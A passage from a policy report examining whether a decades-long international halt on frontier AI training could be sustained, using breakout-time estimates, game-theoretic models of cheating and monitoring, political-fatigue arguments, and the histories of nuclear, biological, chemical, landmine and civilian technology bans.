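The game is a good counterexample to the claim that a halt must always go against a state's interest, but it is weaker evidence that a halt would last. The two states choose only once, without inspectors or penalties, and they lose nothing by waiting, because one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely even if both halt. Governments in a thirty-year halt would have to make the choice repeatedly while bearing the losses from delay.

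### Breakout time

In nuclear diplomacy, "breakout time" is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb once it decided to. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited the country's centrifuges and enriched uranium to lengthen its breakout time from an estimated two or three months to at least a year. This was meant to give other governments time to notice and respond.

For AI, breakout time would be the time from the start of a violation to a finished dangerous system. Suppose a government seizes 100,000 H100-equivalents on its own territory, and a dangerous training run takes 10²⁷ FLOP when the halt begins. The table shows how long the training alone would take if the number of chips stayed fixed.

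| When the violation starts | Algorithms improve 1.1-fold a year | 1.2-fold | 1.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| After 5 years | 6 months | 4 months | 4 weeks |
| After 10 years | 3.5 months | 6 weeks | 3 days |
| After 20 years | 6 weeks | 1 week | half an hour |

The shortest times are unrealistic because they leave out preparation, which would soon take longer than training. But a government could do much of the preparation in secret before using any monitored chips, so other countries might see only the last part of the project.

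The countries enforcing the halt would need to detect the violation, agree on what it meant and act. If that took six months, they could stop a nine-month training run but not a six-week one. Once runs were too short to stop, these countries could only threaten to punish the violator afterwards. A government that expected to control a superintelligence might not fear this threat, and if it lost control, punishment would come too late to matter. The inference-only chips described earlier would help more than faster diplomacy.

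*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, adds monitoring to the game. In its main example, the leader is six months ahead when both countries stop. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the halt, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. Because its computing power keeps growing, it would need 8.6 months if it resumed after one year and 5.7 months if it resumed after two. Complying is worth 2.5 to each country, an advance that the other side doesn't answer in time is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. A violator caught in time ends up in the race, so a 32% chance of this is enough to make cheating no better than complying.

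If inspectors kept working at the same intensity, that chance would fall to 17% after two years because they would have less time. Governments could pay for more monitoring, but after about 19 months the necessary monitoring would cost more than the halt was worth to them. If monitoring cost half as much, the halt could last about 32 months. If it cost twice as much, the two countries wouldn't agree to a halt.

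Gan calls these numbers illustrative, so the dates aren't forecasts. He also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which a chip freeze would prevent. Better algorithms would shorten the time available much as more computing power would, though more slowly if governments controlled research.

Retaliation in his example means going back to the race, which is also dangerous for the country that retaliates. Under the much higher risks in the scenario he based the example on, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than race against it. The leader's threat to retaliate becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. Safety research can therefore make defection more tempting but also make deterrence more credible.

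Weaker detection could attract more violators, as a model of nuclear proliferation illustrates. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) considers what happens if AI helps secret weapons programmes more than it helps inspectors, and assumes that two or three more states would then try to build a bomb. In the most extreme scenario, these attempts more than triple the ten-year risk measure, and the chance of undetected proliferation reaches 76%. A very large investment in detection removes 64% of the risk in a milder scenario but only 37.5% in the extreme one. The model assumes the extra attempts, so it can't show that states would behave this way, but it does suggest that governments should improve detection before the technology favours violators.

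### Which losses are permanent

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He sorts them into four groups and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production | |
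| Limits on training | | Training spreads over many small sites; research restrictions fail | Algorithms keep improving; a new method needs far less training compute |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can copy itself and run without people |
| Politics | Companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more countries | |

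Barnett wrote mainly about losing the chance to start a halt, but most of these items could also occur during one. Three of the four reversible items are political, while the almost irreversible ones all involve methods or models that people can copy. A government that left the halt for four years could return under new leaders, but nobody could take back the methods it had published or prove that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Short lapses would therefore do lasting damage to a long halt.

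If a dangerous model appeared, governments would have to restrict inference too, down to clusters of a few chips. Businesses and the public would then lose services they were used to, making the halt much less popular just as it became harder to enforce. Barnett also warns that nobody can identify these points of no return in advance, and he advises governments to act early. That is a good reason to register chips now, but a weaker reason to begin a decades-long halt now, because voters would have to tolerate the halt for more years if it started earlier.

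### Political fatigue

In thirty years, the United States would hold seven or eight presidential elections, and any winner could decide that the halt was a mistake. AI policy has already changed quickly after an election. On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results. Roussel and colleagues cite that order as evidence that governments take the danger more seriously. A president can't end a treaty for other countries as easily, but most treaties let members withdraw.

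In the game, C is the damage that governments believe an uncontrolled system would do, so a halt can fail because people stop worrying. If the halt works, no disaster will remind them of the danger. After 25 years, most voters under 40 would have no adult memory of the debate that led to the halt, and politicians could present the original fears as a panic. Roussel and colleagues report that 64% of Americans want no superintelligence until developers can show it is safe, but these supporters have had to give up very little so far. *Pause For Thought*, a review of a 2023 debate about halting AI, predicts that people who dislike AI will turn against a ban once it affects their laptops and gaming computers.

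Countries outside the halt would add to the pressure. In the same debate, Nora Belrose argued that their progress would set a deadline, after which members would want to lift the ban quickly. Finke recommends letting members withdraw at four months' notice so that they can stay ahead of an outsider who is catching up. That is about as long as the quickest frontier data centre took to build. The MIRI draft treaty requires twelve months. Longer notice protects the countries that stay, but is less reassuring to those that fear being overtaken. As breakout times fell, members might find even four months too long and demand an easier exit.

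The benefits forgone may be the hardest objection to answer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares a dangerous launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, or 1.9 billion in thirty years at that rate. He considers only people who are already alive and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately, at a risk x of killing everyone, then increases their life expectancy if

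(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would be 33%.

Waiting makes sense in Bostrom's models if safety research lowers the risk quickly enough, but the best delay is usually less than ten years. Under the same assumptions, if a thirty-year halt removed the danger completely, only 47% of the people alive at the start would live to benefit. The halt would give them more expected years than an immediate launch only if the launch carried a risk above about 51%. For a fifty-year halt, the launch risk would have to be above 69%. Older and sicker people have the most to lose from waiting, so they have a reason to oppose a long halt even if they fear AI as much as younger people do.

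Bostrom doesn't present this as a complete case for moving fast. He leaves out future generations and says his models don't imply any particular policy. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerationism, the view that people should develop AI as fast as possible, and calls it abhorrent in present circumstances. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival could accept a delay of centuries to avoid a small risk of extinction. But governments answer to living voters, many of whom are ill or have ill relatives, so Bostrom's argument could influence politics even if it is ethically incomplete.

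Voters would also ask advocates of brain emulation whether it was getting any closer. If scientists still couldn't agree after twenty years of waiting that they had emulated a worm, continuing the halt would look pointless.

### What could make a halt stronger

States and companies would give up less by obeying a halt if people could still use existing models, and permitted medical AI could help people live longer. Bostrom imagines that treatments are about to reduce age-related decline by 90%. Fewer people would then die during a fifty-year wait than during a ten-year wait today, and he thinks the longer wait might be reasonable. Medical progress could therefore do more than any penalty to make a long halt acceptable. However, ordinary chips kept for inference would shorten breakout time.

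Habit could also help sustain the halt. After ten or fifteen years, few investors or engineers would still be waiting to resume frontier training. Firms that sold approved models might lobby to keep the halt, since it would protect them from competitors with better models. Restrictions can become normal without much force, and *Pause For Thought* notes that people a century ago would have been surprised to see California almost stop building houses. Habit would do least to restrain a government that feared a rival's secret project.

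Stigma works on individuals. If most scientists thought of training a forbidden system the way they think of making a biological weapon, a violator would have trouble recruiting and more people would report it. Stigma would also increase the damage to a state's reputation if it were caught. The stigma could grow over time, but only if schools, universities and professional bodies kept explaining the danger to people who had never seen it. It would matter less once AI systems could do the research instead of scientists.

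Emulation projects could publish milestones in advance, such as predicting how a particular fly, and later a particular mouse, will behave in a new situation. Independent laboratories could test the results. Finke argues that conditions for relaxing a halt should track the real danger and be easy to verify, but that these aims usually conflict. A successful emulation would be easier to verify than the safety of a superintelligence, though it wouldn't prove that restarting AI development was safe.

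Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Supporters could defend a fixed end date at each election, but companies would also know when to prepare for a race. Governments could reduce the incentive to prepare by making renewal the default unless the conditions had been met. Even then, opponents could cite missed milestones as their best evidence against the halt.

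## How long have weapons bans lasted, and what weakened them?

The separate treaties banning nuclear weapons, biological weapons, chemical weapons and anti-personnel landmines were all still in force in late 2026, the oldest after 56 years and the newest after 27. Members have violated all four, but the treaties have survived. An AI halt might not survive a violation, so how these bans have failed matters at least as much as how long they have lasted.

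### Nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. The five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep theirs, and every other member promised never to get one. Those other members also accept visits from IAEA inspectors, who check that uranium and plutonium stay in peaceful use. France and China didn't join until 1992, and several countries with active weapons programmes also stayed out. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the treaty in its early years to "a white picket fence".

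Israel, India, Pakistan and South Africa all built nuclear bombs outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though Israel probably had its first before the treaty took effect in 1970. North Korea is the only country that joined the treaty, left and then tested a bomb. It joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and carried out its first test in 2006.

Most countries that explored nuclear weapons gave up before acquiring one. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired a weapon. South Africa later destroyed its small arsenal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned the warheads they inherited from the Soviet Union to Russia, according to NTI's *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection*.

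Nuclear inspectors have a mixed record of catching cheats. Until the 1990s they mainly visited sites that governments had declared. Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty from the beginning, spent about a billion dollars on a secret nuclear programme in the 1980s, and the IAEA discovered it only after the Gulf War of 1991. An exile group exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Inspectors did better in North Korea in 1992, when their samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The IAEA gained wider powers after it missed Iraq's programme, but only in countries that agree to them.

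Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) normally review it every five years, and they last agreed on a final document in 2010. In May, the 2026 conference became the third in a row to end without one. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the main obstacle was a statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American diplomats insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had also dropped a call for talks to replace New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals until it expired in February.

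The conference's president called the result "disastrous for this regime", which may be too strong, since members' obligations don't depend on a final document and the treaty had already survived failures to agree on one in 2015 and 2022. An Iranian withdrawal would do more damage. The United States and Israel launched new strikes on Iran in February 2026, and Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that by November Iran's members of parliament were debating whether to leave. A member can leave with only three months' notice. Iranian law allows enrichment to 60%, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*, and weapons typically use uranium at about 90%. A member can therefore do much of the work towards a weapon before it withdraws. Similarly, a country with large inference data centres could do much of the work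 towards prohibited training before it leaves an AI halt.

### Did cheaper enrichment spread the bomb?

The nuclear case is especially useful because one of the hardest steps in making a bomb, enriching uranium, became much cheaper. Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and most uranium bombs need around 90%. The first large American plants separated uranium-235 from the heavier uranium by pumping uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. A gas centrifuge instead spins the gas so that the heavier uranium drifts outwards. Each machine enriches the gas slightly and passes it to the next.

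*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, on how much uranium enrichment changed. The early method used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a few dozen technicians and a handful of engineers could build a centrifuge plant that fit in a school cafeteria, ran on a single diesel generator and made enough uranium for one bomb a year. In 2014, such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million.

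The two main American enrichment plants of the Second World War cost about $1 billion, or some $13 billion in 2014 money. The price of enough enriched uranium for a small bomb programme therefore fell by a factor of about 650. The comparison is rough because the wartime plants were larger and their builders were in a hurry. If chips stopped improving and algorithms improved by a factor of 1.2 a year, the computing cost of a dangerous training run would fall by the same factor in 36 years. If algorithms improved by a factor of 1.6 a year, it would take 14 years.

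Nuclear weapons nevertheless spread more slowly after enrichment got cheaper. Six countries acquired them in the 25 years before 1970, about one every four years, and four have acquired them since, about one every fourteen years. Of those four, only Pakistan used centrifuges for its first bomb. India and North Korea used plutonium, and South Africa enriched uranium by another method.

Governments kept launching nuclear weapons projects after 1970 at about the same rate as before, roughly one every four years. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts seven serious projects launched before 1970 and ten launched between then and 2013. All seven early projects succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the later ten had succeeded by 2013, and those three took about seventeen years.

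#### What the Khan network sold

In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan stole centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands for the European uranium enrichment company Urenco. He used them in Pakistan's bomb programme and later sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya bought a complete kit for an industrial-scale centrifuge plant in 1997, and Khan's network also supplied drawings of a bomb.

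Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that the trade slowed proliferation overall, although it looks like a disaster for the treaty. Khan had stolen incomplete plans for a complicated centrifuge that Urenco had already abandoned, and Pakistan gave up work on a simpler design to use those plans. Kemp estimates that Pakistan took six years to complete its design, while countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves took an average of two. Libya had made little progress by the time it gave up its programme in 2003, when inspectors found much of the equipment still in its original crates.

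All the customers also needed the same distinctive parts, which made them easier to trace. American and British intelligence had thoroughly infiltrated the network by 2000 or soon after. They followed one shipment from the factory to a freighter bound for Libya and had the ship stopped in 2003. Knowledge of the machines later helped saboteurs damage Iran's centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm.

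Montgomery's argument fits Libya well and North Korea reasonably well, since North Korea's first test didn't depend on centrifuges. It fits Iran less well. Iran bought its first designs from the network in 1987, and the public didn't learn about Natanz for another fifteen years. Poor machines delayed Iran's programme, but it eventually developed better ones and could enrich uranium close to weapons grade. Cheap enrichment made a long secret effort possible, even though few countries completed one.

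#### Why so few countries built one

Kemp thinks motives now matter much more than technology in determining which states build nuclear weapons. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014), he concludes that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help, and that a secret plant is extremely hard to detect. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier had disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Sweden and Italy developed centrifuges but went no further because they valued good relations with the United States and its allies more than a bomb. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* similarly argues that American promises to defend allies did far more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and that an AI treaty on the same model would fail.

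Hymans thinks fewer countries could succeed if they tried. He blames political leaders who overrule their engineers, which he considers common in the developing countries behind most later projects. Money doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because the countries that failed were on average richer when they began than those that succeeded. Iraq spent a billion dollars and produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. If programmes usually fail because of bad management, cheaper equipment makes little difference.

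Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that civilian nuclear power gives a country more of the skills needed to build a bomb, but also makes a weapons program easier to detect and the country easier to put under foreign pressure. A similar effect could help an AI halt if developers had to buy chips openly from a few suppliers. Bad management by violators would help less, because the most likely early violators are the United States, China and their leading companies, all of which know how to run large technical projects.

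The centrifuge case is therefore strong evidence that a ban need not fail as soon as its technology gets cheap, but weaker evidence that an AI halt would last for decades. Kemp noted, in remarks reported by Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), that the technologies needed for a bomb have stayed much the same while countries' abilities have grown. AI training methods, by contrast, could keep improving throughout a halt. A centrifuge plant also has no commercial use unless someone wants reactor fuel, whereas a forbidden AI system could do valuable work as soon as it was finished.

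### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and now has nearly 190 members. Members may not develop, produce or keep germs and toxins as weapons, though they may keep small amounts for vaccines and other peaceful purposes. The treaty has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France each have a veto.

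The Soviet Union, one of the three sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, violated it from the first day. In the early 1970s its government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to make medicines and vaccines but worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases as weapons. At its height in the late 1980s, the whole weapons programme employed perhaps 60,000 people, about half of them in Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too.

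The best clue available to outsiders came in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some leading Western scientists found this plausible. The dispute lasted until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Visiting researchers then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

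Defectors revealed facts about the programme that satellites and disease reports could not. It had been hidden for about fifteen years when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it in detail. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of Pasechnik's account.

This is discouraging for a halt that relies on informants. If Biopreparat employed an average of 20,000 people over those fifteen years, its staff worked about 300,000 person-years before the first senior defection. At the 2% yearly chance of reporting per person assumed earlier, that would have produced about 6,000 reports. Most Biopreparat staff knew only part of the plan, and few could travel abroad, so each person's chance of reporting should be much higher in an open country. But a closed state could keep a large AI project secret in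 the same way.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections in talks that began in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch violators and would expose the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories. AI companies could likewise object that inspectors who read their code would expose their secrets. The treaty still had no inspectors in late 2026, and the American government accuses Russia and North Korea of keeping biological weapons programmes, which both deny.

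Biotechnology has become far cheaper in the meantime. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and around $500 in 2022. In 2016 Canadian researchers recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail, for about $100,000. No known surge in state bioweapons programmes has followed. That is somewhat reassuring, but without inspections nobody can say with confidence how many states are cheating.

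### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has much better inspections. It took effect in 1997, has 193 members and bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them while international inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical factories.

Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of these stocks in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. This is probably the greatest success of any disarmament treaty. It shows that great powers will give up a whole class of weapons under foreign inspection, although Washington and Moscow had by then lost most of their interest in using them.

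The Chemical Weapons Convention depends on governments to declare their weapons honestly. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It handed over 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In 2017 its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed about 90 more people, according to investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW had doubted Syria's declaration for years but couldn't search the country freely. The government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's in December 2024 has invited inspectors in, and the OPCW said in 2025 that more than 100 sites might be connected with the old programme.

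Russia declared the largest stockpile of chemical weapons and finished destroying it in 2017. A year later, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. The attack was possible without hiding much Novichok, because a small bottle holds enough to kill many people.

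No member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has ever used its right to demand a short-notice inspection of another member, even Syria, although the governing council can block one only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. An accuser might have to reveal secret intelligence, and would look foolish if inspectors found nothing. Each year without a challenge also makes the first one seem more hostile. An AI treaty could avoid this by sending inspectors to some sites at random, so that a visit wouldn't be an accusation.

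Delays would also be a bigger problem for AI inspections than for chemical weapons inspections. A country facing a challenge inspection can keep inspectors out of the suspect area for up to 108 hours, or four and a half days, after they arrive. That may be too little time to remove every trace of a chemical factory, but someone could delete a model and drive sixteen AI chips away in an afternoon.

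### Anti-personnel landmines

Of the four bans, only the landmine ban has recently had several members leave. The Ottawa Convention took effect in 1999 and forbids members to make, keep, sell or use mines set off by a person's presence. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Russia, China and the United States never joined.

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty report on their own stocks each year, and campaign groups do most of the checking. Known violations have been fairly few. Journalists and campaigners reported that Yemen's forces had laid mines in 2011, and Yemen admitted it in 2013. Human Rights Watch found evidence that Ukraine fired mines into the city of Izium in 2022, while Russia held it.

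Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania announced in March 2025 that they intended to leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland followed in April. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026, after they had been members for roughly 13 to 22 years. All five border Russia, which has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Their governments argued that they could no longer deny their own armies a cheap way to slow an invasion. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for this. Norway also borders Russia but decided to stay, so the Russian threat alone doesn't explain the withdrawals. About 160 countries remain in the treaty.

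None of the five needed to cheat, since the treaty allows withdrawal with six months' notice. They also lost very little by leaving, because their main allies sympathised and any competent arms factory can make a mine. This suggests that a member of an AI halt may leave quickly and openly once a hostile neighbour outside the agreement appears to be gaining an advantage.

### How an AI halt compares

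| Ban | Cost of a violation | Who could do it | Inspection | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | From $20 million for a small enrichment plant; $1 billion for Iraq's failed programme | Perhaps 40 states, though Hymans doubts it | Regular, mostly at declared sites | Very high for deterrence, low in battle |
| Biological | Uncertain and falling | Most states and some small groups | None | Low for most armies |
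| Chemical | Low | Any state with a chemical industry and some small groups | Regular at declared sites; no challenge inspections yet | Low against protected troops |
| Landmines | A few dollars a mine | Any army and many rebel groups | Members' own reports | High on a long border |
| AI halt | $1 billion in the earlier illustration, falling every year | A few states and companies at first, many more later | Good at large sites, poor at small ones | Possibly decisive |

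Military value seems to explain more of this record than cost does. Armies had lost interest in most chemical weapons before governments agreed to destroy them. Landmines are cheap and useful, and five governments withdrew from the ban on them once they felt threatened. The NPT is the main exception, since it has lasted even though a bomb is extremely valuable to a country that fears invasion. But the treaty let the five strongest powers keep their bombs, and they could offer their allies protection. An AI halt would require the United States and China to give up a technology that both expect to bring military and economic power, and neither has an ally strong enough to protect it from the other.

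An AI halt would start with an advantage over chemical weapons bans, because only a few companies can train the largest models. The ability to make chemical weapons was never so concentrated. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people with sarin it had made itself. Its attempts to spread anthrax killed nobody, which suggests that skill can remain a barrier after the materials become affordable. The halt would lose its advantage as dangerous training runs got smaller and more groups could carry them out.

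Muhammad Amir argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that nuclear weapons need visible facilities, while AI depends on chips, data and talent spread around the world. This contrast holds for small training runs but not for large ones. A data centre with 100,000 chips is much easier to see from space than a centrifuge plant the size of a cafeteria. Inspectors might therefore have an easier job in the first years of a halt than the IAEA has had, as long as governments let them in.

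The greatest difference between these bans and a halt on AI development is how much harm a single violation can do. The NPT was still worth keeping after Pakistan acquired nuclear weapons, because a world with nine nuclear powers is safer than one with thirty. Nobody abandoned the Chemical Weapons Convention after the Khan Shaykhun attack. Each violation of these bans causes limited harm, and the ban can still prevent others. But if one group trains an AI system that it can't control, or that gives it power over everyone else, there may be nothing left for the halt to prevent.

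By that stricter standard, these treaties have done much worse than their ages suggest. The biological ban was broken before it took effect. Syria used chlorine as a weapon within a year of joining the chemical treaty. The NPT did better, because attempts such as Iraq's and Libya's failed, and 36 years passed before a country that had joined tested a bomb. But India, which had not joined, tested one after four years, and a dangerous AI system built in a country outside the halt would be no safer than one built by a member.

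## How long have bans on civilian technologies lasted, and what ended them?

Weapons treaties mainly restrain governments and armies. An AI halt would also have to restrain companies, scientists and patients hoping for cures, so bans on civilian technologies are in some ways a closer comparison.

| Restriction | Began | Position in late 2026 | Who wanted the technology | What ended or weakened it |
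|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Japan | 1588 | Ended in the 1850s and 1860s | Farmers, later feudal lords | Foreign warships |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | 1974 | Ended in 1975; most of the later rules had gone by the early 1980s | Biologists, then drug companies | The feared harm didn't appear |
| Growing human embryos past 14 days | 1990 (UK) | In force, under review | Researchers studying miscarriage and birth defects | Better ways to keep embryos alive |
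| Heritable genome editing | 2003 (China) | In force, though one scientist broke it in 2018 | A few scientists, companies and families | A cheap new technique |
| Civil supersonic flight over US land | 1973 | In force, with a repeal proposed | Aircraft makers and airlines | Quieter flight and a change of policy |
| Commercial whaling | 1985–86 season | In force, but three countries allow it | Whalers in Japan, Norway and Iceland | Exemptions and withdrawal |
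| CFCs | 1989 | In force | Makers of refrigerators, foam and sprays | Illegal production in China, since stopped |

### Guns in Japan

Japan's supposed abandonment of guns is the longest of these cases and the most doubtful. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese armies soon used them in large numbers. Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, claimed in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese then gave up guns for over two centuries and went back to swords. A Nippon Foundation text about Perrin includes the argument that Japan's experience should be a model for controlling nuclear weapons. In *A Giant Step Back*, a review published the same year as the book, Watt couldn't see how the story proved Perrin's wider conclusion that an economy without growth can support a prosperous and civilised life.

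Historians of Japan have since rejected the central claim as well. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) summarises their findings. The warlord Hideyoshi Toyotomi ordered villagers to hand over their weapons in 1588, but his officials mostly enforced limits on who could carry swords, a mark of rank. Villagers kept guns to protect their crops from boar and deer. In 1687, villagers in one domain owned more than 1,000 guns and its samurai owned 200. One mountain district had 436 guns for 955 households in 1745, and 586 guns by 1836.

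The government punished private violence harshly, so these guns seldom killed people. In a 1610 order, it threatened to kill everyone in any village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water. Domains kept registers of guns, and villages decided who could be trusted with one. Enomoto cites a man who lost the use of his gun because his neighbours thought he was selfish.

Japan had a licensing system for guns. The shogunate, the military government that ruled from 1603, also strictly limited gunmaking, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from Japan's transport and tourism ministry. Without wars, gunsmiths had little reason to improve their designs, and most Japanese guns in 1850 still worked much like those of 1600. An AI halt would similarly aim to let people keep using old models while preventing anyone from making better ones.

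Japan's gun controls began to fail in the decades before 1853, as outlaws acquired unregistered guns. Foreign pressure then ended them. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in 1854, and Western fleets bombarded Kagoshima and Shimonoseki in the 1860s. Feudal lords bought modern rifles abroad, and some used them to overthrow the shogunate in 1868. Two and a half centuries of restraint had depended on peace at home and very little contact with countries that kept improving their weapons.

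Japan's strict modern gun law dates from 1945, when the American-led occupation ordered the government to disarm the population. By the end of March 1946, officials had confiscated about 815,000 handguns, machine guns and rifles, and police were inspecting homes, but some people buried their weapons. The resulting ban on private guns, with exceptions such as hunting, has lasted 80 years. The confiscation is a better precedent for collecting dangerous equipment than anything the shoguns did, but few governments could search homes as freely as one under military occupation.

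### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and insert it into bacteria. Some feared the bacteria might escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone the most worrying experiments. The request had no legal force, but there were no known violations.

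This moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules matched to each experiment's apparent risk. Riskier experiments required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in 1976, began to loosen them within three years, and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

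The main reason was that the feared harm didn't appear. Researchers found that the usual laboratory strain of bacteria survived poorly in the human gut. In one test, they exposed mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus, and the risk of infection proved very low. Commercial interest also grew quickly. In 1977, a San Francisco team racing to copy the insulin gene used carrier DNA that the NIH hadn't yet certified. Five years later, American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria.

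Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can restrain themselves for a few months when their field is small, they share a worry, and they expect to resume work soon, but it offers little support for a halt of several decades. Biologists could also test their fears in a sealed laboratory, so each year without an accident gave them some evidence about the risk. During an AI halt, nobody would be training the systems that people feared, so a quiet decade would provide little evidence about whether those systems were dangerous.

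### Limits that science caught up with

The 14-day limit on embryo research looks much more durable. Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* explains that a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed it as a compromise. Around day 14 a faint line called the primitive streak appears, the embryo's main layers of cells start to form, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Parliament made the limit law in 1990, and many other countries adopted a version of it.

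For the next 26 years, the limit stopped no experiments. When Parliament passed the law, growing an embryo in a dish for more than 14 days was "a purely imaginary notion," according to Bristows' *Human embryo research*. In 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, then ended the experiments to stay within the limit.

Pressure to change the rule followed quickly. The International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed its support for the limit in 2021. Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, has recommended extending it to 28 days (Progress Educational Trust, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*), and cites the new ability to sustain embryos as one reason. With a longer limit, researchers hope to learn why pregnancies fail and how some birth defects arise.

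Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research is still in force while the Nuffield Council on Bioethics reviews it, according to the council's *Public dialogue* (updated December 2026). The Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 in November 2026 to let scientists create embryos for research but kept the 14-day limit, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026). Scientists can partly get round the limit by using stem cells to build structures that resemble an embryo of about 14 days, because many laws don't count these structures as embryos.

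The British limit is 36 years old, but embryologists have been able to exceed it for only about ten. Those ten years are the better comparison with a halt, because companies could exceed an AI compute threshold on the day it took effect. Ten years of compliance is still encouraging, but embryologists work in licensed laboratories, have modest commercial prospects and would lose their careers by cheating.

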